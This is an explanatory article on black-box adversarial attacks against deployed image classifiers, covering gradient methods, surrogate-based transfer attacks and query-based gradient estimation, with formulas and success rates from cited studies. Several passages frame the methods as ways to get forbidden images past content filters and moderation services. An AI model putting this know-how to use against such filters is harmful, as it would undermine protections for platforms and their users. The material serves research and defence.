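# Black-box attacks on deployed image and audio classifiers and the practical threat they pose

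## What is a black-box attack on a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Image classifiers tag photographs, screen uploads for nudity or violence, and match faces. Audio classifiers recognise spoken words or identify speakers. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. A black-box attack makes a classifier misclassify an input without access to its weights. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter usually lacks that access, because the filter runs on the provider's servers and an outsider can only submit pictures and see the results, if any are returned.

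A white-box attack, by contrast, uses the classifier's weights. Researchers developed white-box methods first, and most black-box attacks are ways to do without something those methods need.

### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

A classifier computes scores and then uses them to choose a label. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, a network produces ten numbers, one for each digit, and the label is the digit with the largest number (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2016). With only two categories, the program can compare a single score with a threshold. Commercial services often return both scores and labels. OpenAI's moderation model, which developers use to screen text and images, returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*,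 2026). Scores are more useful to an attacker than labels. If an alteration lowers a score from 0.99 to 0.97, the label stays the same, and the attacker can tell only from the score that the alteration helped.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it while a person still perceives it correctly. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes too small to notice could make an image network give a wrong label. The change is called the perturbation, written δ, so for an original image x the model receives x + δ.

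To keep the change inconspicuous, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow. They can measure its size by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or the L2 norm, which is the overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation of size 1 by either measure. Shifting all 10,000 pixels of a small image by 0.02 gives an L∞ size of 0.02 but an L2 size of 2. Some researchers, including Szegedy and colleagues, set no budget and look for the smallest perturbation that works.

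An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a specific wrong label. The two are equivalent for a filter that only answers "allowed" or "forbidden". For a service with thousands of labels, an untargeted attack is much easier, since getting a picture of a dog labeled as anything else is easier than getting it labeled as a fire engine. The success rate is the share of attempted inputs that fool the target under a study's own definition of success, so it means little unless the reader knows the budget and whether the attack was targeted. According to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, evaluations usually start from images that the target classifies correctly, so errors it would have made anyway do not count.

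### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by its own weight and adds up the products. For example, a filter might score a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels this way and block it if the score is above zero. If each of the 10,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, the attacker can make a pixel darker by 0.02 where its weight is positive and brighter by 0.02 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2. An image that scored +1 now scores −1 and passes, although no pixel has changed by more than about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file.

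Random noise of the same strength would have almost no effect. If each pixel is equally likely to get brighter or darker, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with handwritten digits. The classifier still got 51% of the images right when heavy random noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

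*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. If the classifier has weights w, adding a perturbation δ to an input x changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·δ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, no pixel value can change by more than ε, and the perturbation that raises the score most is δ = ε·sign(w), where sign(w) is +1 for each positive weight and −1 for each negative one. This raises the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight, so the increase grows with n even when ε is fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01, changing each value by 0.02 can raise the score by about 30.

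Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are built to behave almost linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation. A later experiment counts against it. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend only at the boundaries between regions, so if the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Theorists are still working on the question. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, studies the type of network common in image recognition.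 The arithmetic is certain for linear classifiers but is better treated as an intuition for deep networks.

### The gradient, FGSM and PGD

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each giving how fast the output would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017) that for a linear classifier the gradient is simply the weights. For a neural network it differs from image to image, but anyone who holds the weights can compute it quickly with backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network.

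Attackers normally take the gradient of the loss, written L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low score, so raising it pushes the model towards an error. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and x′ is the adversarial example. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

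On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits reached an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, though people can still read the digits. Much smaller changes can be enough on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label a photograph received from GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, by altering each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

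A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates how badly a model can fail for this reason or others like it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the rule as

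xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the budget. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005, a pixel can use up its budget in four steps, and the remaining steps correct pixels that moved the wrong way. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may repeat the whole run from several such points.

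Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard test of a model's resistance, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Both formulas contain ∇ₓ L, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker lacks these and can instead use a transfer attack or a query-based attack. A transfer attack computes the gradient on a surrogate model that the attacker controls, and relies on the target misclassifying the resulting inputs too. A query-based attack sends inputs to the target and uses its outputs to improve them step by step, often by estimating the gradient. Attacks are less effective without the weights. One network that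 Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% against black-box ones.

### How much access an attacker has

"Black-box" covers different situations. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) sorted them by what real products return, and Suya and colleagues extended the scheme to attackers who can send no queries. The first row of the table is white-box access, and the other four are black-box. Most of the commercial examples come from those two papers, so the products may behave differently now.

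| The attacker has | Attacks open to them | Kind of product |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | FGSM and PGD directly | Vision models that anyone can download |
| All the scores | Score-based attacks, which use the target's confidence scores | Clarifai's detector for sexual images (Ilyas and colleagues); OpenAI's moderation model (OpenAI) |
| The top few scores | Score-based attacks, while the relevant label stays on the list | Google Cloud Vision, a general image-labelling service (Ilyas and colleagues) |
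| The label only | Label-only attacks, which use just the final decision | Photo apps that add tags without scores (Ilyas and colleagues); face matching that answers "match" or "no match" (Suya and colleagues) |
| No queries | Transfer attacks, with no feedback before the real attempt | A malware filter on a victim's own network (Suya and colleagues) |

An attacker with a higher level of access can also use every method further down.

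The third row simplifies what happens in practice. According to Google's developer documentation, the caller can set the maximum number of results, but Ilyas and colleagues found that the number of labels varied between queries and that the scores did not add up to one, so they could not treat the scores as probabilities. Suya and colleagues think an attacker of a deployed service is most likely to have access to the top few scores, but they found only one attack designed for that situation among the 164 they surveyed. Much of the published research therefore assumes either more information or less than a typical service provides.

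Both the number of queries and what each one returns matter. In 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack cost about $2,400. A provider may also limit the rate of queries or become suspicious. Suya and colleagues mention that some models run in encrypted form on the attacker's own hardware, where nobody counts the queries.

A black-box attacker still knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, knows what task it performs and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for attackers who know somewhat more, such as the network's design or the kind of data used to train it. Without the weights, a gray-box attacker still has to transfer attacks from a surrogate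 model or query the target, but can use the extra knowledge to build a better surrogate or make a better first guess.

### The model is one part of a system

In a laboratory test the researcher often hands the altered pixels straight to the model. A deployed service puts several stages around it. A typical image filter works like this:

1. The user uploads a file, or a camera takes a picture.
2. Preprocessing resizes, crops or compresses the image to suit the model.
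3. The model computes scores.
4. A decision rule turns the scores into an action, such as publishing or blocking.
5. In some systems a person reviews doubtful or reported cases.

Each stage can spoil an attack that works on the model alone. Shrinking a photograph blends neighbouring pixels, which may weaken a perturbation that depends on their exact values. If the input comes from a camera, the attacker cannot set pixel values directly and has to alter the object being photographed.

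The provider or its customer sets the decision rule and can change it without changing the model. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user described an image that the moderation model had flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. An attacker who assumed a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped lowering the score too early. Biggio and colleagues had already recommended pushing the score as far as the budget allows, because a slight change of threshold undoes an attack that stops just past it.

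Human review is harder to get past, because a person can, by definition, still recognize an adversarial example for what it is. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says developers can use the results to filter content, send a request for review or intervene with accounts that submit flagged material. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that combines several models and sends the cases it marks as uncertain to security analysts. An attacker facing such a system needs an input that the models misclassify with high confidence, because a borderline score triggers human review.

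*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have largely ignored the systems around deployed models. It says they give attackers free access to an isolated model, then expect the model alone to withstand them. This criticism applies most strongly to white-box studies, but it also applies to black-box studies run on a copy of a model in the researchers' own laboratory. Only a trial on the live service tests the whole system.

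### From spam filters to hosted networks

Black-box attacks are older than deep learning. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear spam filter while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli, who tell this history, count Lowd and Meek's work among the pioneering black-box attacks. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks. Biggio and colleagues evaded detectors of malicious PDF files, and also considered an attacker who lacks the model and trains a surrogate on similar data. Szegedy and colleagues fooled image classifiers, and found that many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues combined these ideas to attack a deep network hosted by the company MetaMind. They saw only the labels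 it returned and trained a surrogate on them, then did the same with models hosted by Amazon and Google. They presented the work as the first practical attack on a remotely hosted deep network by someone who knew neither the model nor its training data. However, they had created the models through their own accounts. Two years later Ilyas and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a finished product that Google had trained on its own data.

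## How can an input made to fool one model also fool another?

Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that adversarial examples tend to fool more than one network, and transfer attacks rely on this. The attacker obtains a surrogate model that does roughly the same job as the target, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and sends the resulting image to the target. The trial and error happens on the attacker's computer, so the provider may see nothing until the finished image arrives.

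For a common task such as labelling photographs, the attacker can download a public network and use it as the surrogate. For a more specialised task, they may have to train one, which can take tens of thousands of labelled examples. Papernot and colleagues used the target's outputs as labels instead of collecting a labelled dataset of that size.

### Training a surrogate on the target's own answers

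Their task was simple: recognising handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. They uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, to MetaMind. The company's software trained a network on them in 36 hours and reported an accuracy of 94.97%. The attack itself made no use of those 50,000 images. It went as follows:

1. Collect a small starting set of digit images.
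2. Send each image to the target and record the label it returns.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one with the rule x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x)), where F_y is the surrogate's score for the label y that the target gave, and λ is the step size, here 0.1.
5. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

Step 4 keeps the number of queries manageable. When the researchers trained the surrogate on random noise, it learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. Images made by the rule still resemble digits, and they lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them reveal more about where it switches from one digit to another. The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

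The researchers then ran FGSM on the surrogate with ε = 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and sent the resulting images to MetaMind. With a starting set of 150 MNIST images that MetaMind had not trained on, its model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples. With a starting set of 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it misclassified 78.72%.

The surrogates were poor digit recognisers. The one that began with trackpad drawings correctly classified only 67% of ordinary test digits, but Papernot and colleagues found no strong link between a surrogate's accuracy and how well its adversarial examples transferred. The surrogate's design mattered somewhat more. When they attacked a network on their own computer, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%, and the three lowest came from surrogates without convolutional layers, the small sliding filters that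 most image networks of the time used.

For models hosted by Amazon and Google, the researchers tried both a neural network and logistic regression (a linear classifier) as surrogates. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each target misclassified, again with ε = 0.3.

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
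| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000 | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

In the rows with 2,000 queries, the attacker uses two refinements. After the third round, the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen images per round instead of all of them, and the step in the rule periodically changes direction. Together, these refinements kept most of the benefit of 6,400 queries with less than a third as many.

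These rates are high partly because the conditions were easy. A change of 0.3 is almost five times the limit researchers usually set for photographs. The counts also include digits that the targets would have got wrong anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, the type for which small changes provably add up. The rate was between 64% and 69% against a network the researchers had trained for a somewhat harder task, distinguishing 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

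The method does not depend on neural networks. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), the companion paper to *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, reports that surrogates could match the labels of several other types of classifier more than 80% of the time. A more serious objection came from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017). In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, they considered the approach impractical for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 categories, because it would take an enormous number of queries.

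### Surrogates trained on generated images

Image generators have since made suitable training pictures much easier to get. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, asked a commercial-style image generator for "a photo of a" followed by the name of each category that the target recognises. They trained a surrogate on the pictures, each labelled with the category in its prompt. They then sent some of the pictures to the target, once each, and adjusted the surrogate to match the labels it returned.

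Most of the surrogate's accuracy came from the generator. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the surrogate reached 80.6% accuracy before any queries were sent to the target. After 200,000 queries it reached 87.86%, compared with about 93% for the target. With 100 categories, its accuracy before any queries was 45.5%. Earlier methods that also used no real photographs had to learn everything from the target, and with 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 they did little better than guessing.

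The gain in attack success was smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a success rate of 98.68%, but untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 64% to 71% of the time after 150,000 queries. The best earlier method in the same comparison reached 33% to 55%. All the targets were standard networks in the laboratory. The approach also depends on categories that a short prompt can describe, such as "church" or "parachute". A provider's private definition of forbidden content would be harder to put into a prompt, and the attacker would probably need more of the target's answers to learn it.

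### Why errors carry over

The linear filter from the previous section shows how closely a surrogate must match its target. An attacker who knew all 10,000 weights could lower a picture's score from +1 to −1 and get it past the filter. Suppose the attacker knows only a surrogate's weights, and a share p of them have the same sign as the filter's. Each matching pixel lowers the score by 0.0002 and each mismatched pixel raises it by the same amount, so the total drop is 2 × (2p − 1). If p is 0.5, as with random guessing, the score doesn't change. If p is 0.8, the score drops by 1.2 and the picture passes. With twice the perturbation, a p of 0.65 gives the same drop.

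In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. If the attacker moves the image a small distance ε (in L2 norm) along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ, where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. On this account, attacks transfer because different models have partly aligned gradients.

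Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind after experiments on digits and small photographs. Papernot and colleagues tested it by comparing the signs of each surrogate's gradients with those of its target over the 10,000 MNIST test images. The signs agreed far more often than expected by chance, mainly in the middle of the image, where the digits are. Surrogates with lower transfer rates agreed with the target on fewer pixels.

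*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five large networks trained on ImageNet and found that their gradients were almost at right angles to each other. Yet untargeted attacks built on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Random noise of similar strength fooled the networks much less often, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

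One way to reconcile these findings is that a slight alignment can be enough. In a space of 150,528 pixel values, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would look like zero on most plots but would be nearly twenty times larger than that. By the formula above, the attacker would then need about twenty times the perturbation that the target's own gradient would require. Liu and colleagues did find that transfer took much larger changes. Perturbations averaging less than 2 of the 256 grey levels fooled the network they came from but transferred poorly. The transfer rates above came from perturbations averaging about 23 levels, which is a lot for an attack that people are not supposed to notice. (The average here is the root mean square, the L2 size adjusted for the number of pixels.)

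Liu and colleagues also studied decision boundaries, the places where a network switches from one label to another. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish by varying amounts in two directions, the gradient of one network and a random direction at right angles to it, and mapped the labels that each network gave. All five networks stopped labelling the image as an anemone fish at similar points. An attack can therefore transfer between two networks with different gradients if it pushes the image far enough past a boundary that they roughly share.

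This raises the question of why separately trained networks would have similar boundaries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks pick up the same faint but useful patterns in their training pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

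E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over all images. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A dog's ears might be a robust feature, since a small perturbation cannot remove them. A fine texture that is more common in pictures of dogs than of cats could be useful for classification but not robust. People would not notice it, but training only for accuracy does nothing to stop a network from relying on it. Two networks trained on similar pictures would probably both learn it, and a perturbation that reverses it would fool both.

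The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the patterns in adversarial perturbations carry real information. The researchers chose a new category at random for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network see that category, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the labels look wrong, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Only the perturbation matches the label. A new network trained on these images nevertheless classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats, dogs and so on, which would be very surprising if they had only exploited quirks of one network.

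This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the result. It does not cover every case, since Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that use no such features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also disputes how alien these features are, arguing that they rely on the same underlying patterns as robust features. Shared features and aligned gradients are compatible explanations, because if two networks depend on the same texture, both of their gradients will point partly towards changing it.

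### How researchers raised transfer rates

PGD beats FGSM in white-box attacks but can do worse in transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues explained this by analogy with overfitting, in which a network fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. Similarly, an image fitted closely to one surrogate over many small steps may exploit details that no other network has. As they gave the attack more steps, its success on other networks fell.

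Their remedy was momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

Here g is the running total of gradients, which starts at zero, and α is the step size. The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and dividing by it stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and a value of about 1 worked best. A pixel's contributions add up when its gradient keeps the same sign and mostly cancel when the sign keeps changing. The attack therefore follows directions that persist over many steps and is less likely to settle on a change that exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate. Dong and colleagues confirmed that successive steps became more consistent. They also mention a more mundane possible reason for the improvement,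 which is that steadier steps produce a larger L2 change within the same L∞ budget.

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) described an attack that, with a probability of one half at each step, randomly resizes the image and pads it with a randomly positioned black border before computing the gradient. The gradient ∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y) becomes ∇ₓ L(T(xᵗ), y), where T is the random transformation. A perturbation that works only when the pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters no longer raises the loss reliably, so the attack has to find one that tolerates small shifts. Some of the same researchers had previously used these transformations as a defence.

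The two methods work well together. The table shows how often attacks built on Inception-v3, an image network from Google, fooled that network and two others. Xie and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 15 of the 256 grey levels.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
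| Many small steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Many steps with random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| Many steps with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| Many steps with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

Resizing can backfire, however. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that it harms transfer when the surrogate has itself had training to resist adversarial examples.

Attackers can also use several surrogates at once. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four ImageNet networks and looked for images that fooled the combination. A fifth network correctly classified at most 6% of these images. When the images were made using a single network, other networks correctly classified 5% to 39% of them, even though the perturbations were larger.

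A simple calculation suggests why averaging the gradients of several surrogates helps. Suppose that each network's gradient has a part common to all networks, of length 1, and a part unique to that network, of length 4, and that the unique parts point in unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between one surrogate's gradient and the target's is then 1/17, or about 0.06. Averaging four surrogates keeps the common part but halves the length of the unique part, which raises the cosine to about 0.11. A perturbation of the same size is then almost twice as effective against the target.

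Dong and colleagues got better results by averaging the networks' raw scores, which the networks then convert into probabilities. With momentum and three surrogates, their attack fooled ResNet-152 69.6% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the best single surrogate. They won both the targeted and untargeted attack contests at NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference.

Other methods attack the surrogate's internal features, the numbers its middle layers compute before the final scores. These layers respond to things like textures and parts of objects, which different networks are more likely to have in common than the last steps of their calculations. One early method starts from a finished adversarial example and enlarges the change it causes in a chosen layer. A later one, the Feature Importance-aware Attack, first estimates which features matter for recognising the object. It hides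 random parts of the image many times and averages the resulting gradients, so that features that matter only by accident tend to drop out. It then alters the image to suppress the important features.

### Why a chosen wrong label transfers less well

Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks built on one network almost always produced the chosen label on that network, but did so at most 4% of the time on the other networks they tested. Untargeted attacks with similar perturbations usually succeeded on those other networks.

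Maps of decision boundaries help to explain why untargeted attacks transfer between networks more readily than targeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the region where the target model gives the correct label, and the edge of that region is in a similar place for different networks. A targeted attack also has to reach the region for the attacker's chosen label. Farther from the original image, even networks of very similar design assigned different labels. Each map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attack that followed a single gradient would usually never reach the chosen label.

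Using several surrogates helped here too. Targeted attacks built on four networks made the fifth output the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time. On a map of one such attack, the regions where the four surrogates output the chosen label overlapped closely. The fifth network's region was in about the same place but much smaller, and so easier to miss.

The number of labels affects how well targeted attacks transfer. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, the best targeted and untargeted attacks by Shi and colleagues both succeeded about 71% of the time. The poor transfer of targeted attacks therefore does not protect a filter that outputs only "allowed" or "forbidden".

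### Laboratory results in 2026

These methods are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different images and networks, with different limits on how much an image could be altered. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and retested them under common conditions. They used 1,000 photographs and let each pixel change by up to 16 grey levels. Unless a method required something else, the surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another.

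The table gives the lowest and highest success rates of some untargeted attacks within each group of targets.

| Attack built on ResNet-50 | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps | 18–37% | 8–16% |
| Momentum | 37–58% | 15–28% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 57–71% | 28–50% |
| Feature Importance-aware Attack | 40–71% | 13–33% |
| Blackbox Feature-driven Attack | 85–94% | 53–86% |
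| Maximin Expected Flatness | 91–95% | 68–89% |
| Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization | 99% | 91–97% |

The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack refines the Feature Importance-aware Attack and is meant to better separate features peculiar to the surrogate from those that other networks share. Maximin Expected Flatness searches for images whose loss stays high even if the pixels shift slightly. Such an image depends less on the surrogate's exact boundaries, so it is more likely to fool a network with slightly different ones. The method in the last row combines many image transformations with random perturbations and adds up the gradients. Transfer to an undefended network that classifies ordinary photographs is therefore close to a solved problem at this budget, even when the surrogate and the target have different designs.

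The choice of surrogates still matters for the simpler methods. A momentum attack using four convolutional networks as surrogates fooled the most resistant transformer 32% of the time, compared with 15% when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. The four-network attack fooled another transformer 68% of the time, so success rates differed widely between targets even when the attack averaged over several similar surrogates.

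Targeted attacks have also improved greatly. The best one in the benchmark, Learn to Transform, chooses a new combination of image transformations at each step. It produced the attacker's chosen label on the seven undefended targets between 42% and 94% of the time. Although designed for untargeted attacks, it clearly beat the methods designed for targeted ones. It was much less effective against defended targets, succeeding less than 3% of the time on four of the five.

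Some of the success rates for untargeted attacks on defended networks are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, even the weakest attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, and most of the stronger ones scored less than 10 percentage points higher. A large part of that 40% probably consists of photographs that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

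The benchmark also shows that progress has been less steady than published results suggested. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did worse than variance tuning, an older improvement on momentum that also uses gradients from nearby images. Some researchers had left the strongest earlier methods out of their comparisons. Others had compared image-transforming methods only with methods that use no transformations, although transforming the image usually helps by itself. Many recent attacks also compute gradients on many copies of each image, so part of their advantage comes from extra computing time, which researchers do not always report.

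The file format can also affect whether an attack transfers. Some researchers tested their attacks on images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. An attacker has to upload a file, and rounding or compression may weaken the perturbation before it reaches the target. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing whether the attack transfers.

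## How can an attacker find an error just by querying a model?

A transfer attack fails when the surrogate's gradient is a poor guide to the target, and the attacker cannot correct the gradient without feedback. A query-based attack can correct it using the target's outputs. Score-based attacks measure how small changes to the input affect the scores. Label-only attacks need a different approach because most small changes don't change the label.

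### Measuring a slope with two queries

Suppose that a filter blocks any image x that scores above 0.5. The attacker wants to know whether it would help to move the image in some direction v, a list of pixel changes with an L2 size of 1. The attacker queries x + 0.01v and x − 0.01v, and the filter returns 0.812 and 0.808. The slope along v is then about

(0.812 − 0.808) / (2 × 0.01) = 0.2

The score rises by 0.2 for each unit of movement along v, so the attacker should move along −v, where a move of 0.1 should lower the score by about 0.02. Lowering the score from 0.81 to 0.5 in this one direction would take a move of 1.55, even if the slope stayed the same, so the attacker needs to combine many directions.

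This technique, called finite differences, depends on a sensible step size. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry point out in *Prior Convictions* (2018) that smaller steps give a more accurate slope but are more vulnerable to noise and limited precision. If the filter in the example rounded its scores to two decimal places, it would return 0.81 both times and the slope would appear to be zero. Steps of ±0.05 would give 0.82 and 0.80, and the attacker would again get the right slope.

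Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used finite differences to attack a large image network. Their attack, also called ZOO, changes one pixel value at a time:

ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ changes only the i-th value, h is the step size (0.0001 in the experiments) and f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower. For an untargeted attack, f is the logarithm of the correct label's score minus the logarithm of the highest other score, so the label changes once f drops below zero. A well-trained network often assigns almost all its confidence to one label, and without the logarithms, changes in the other scores would be hard to detect.

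Measuring a complete gradient this way takes a very large number of queries. The target, Inception-v3, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which contain 268,203 values. At two queries per value, one gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore measures 128 values at a time and adjusts them before measuring others. It also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, with only 3,072 values to adjust, and enlarges it to fit the image. For harder images, it later switches to finer grids and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

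On 150 ImageNet photographs, ZOO's untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time within 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries per image. The perturbations were about three times as large as those of a leading white-box attack but still hard to see. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also made Inception-v3 classify a picture of a bagel as a grand piano, which took about 3.9 million queries. Transfer is weakest for targeted attacks, so the extra queries can be worthwhile. On handwritten digits, ZOO produced the chosen label 98.9% of the time, compared with at most 27% for attacks that used a surrogate trained by Papernot and colleagues' method.

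### Estimating the gradient from random directions

An attacker can learn more per query by changing every pixel at once. In their 2018 paper on limited queries, Ilyas and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies, or NES, an older method for optimising a function without its gradient. The estimate is

∇F(x) ≈ (1 / σn) · Σ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

where F is the score of the label the attacker wants, σ is the step size and the sum runs over n random directions δᵢ. Each direction is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one per pixel value. The directions come in opposite pairs, so that every δ has a matching −δ.

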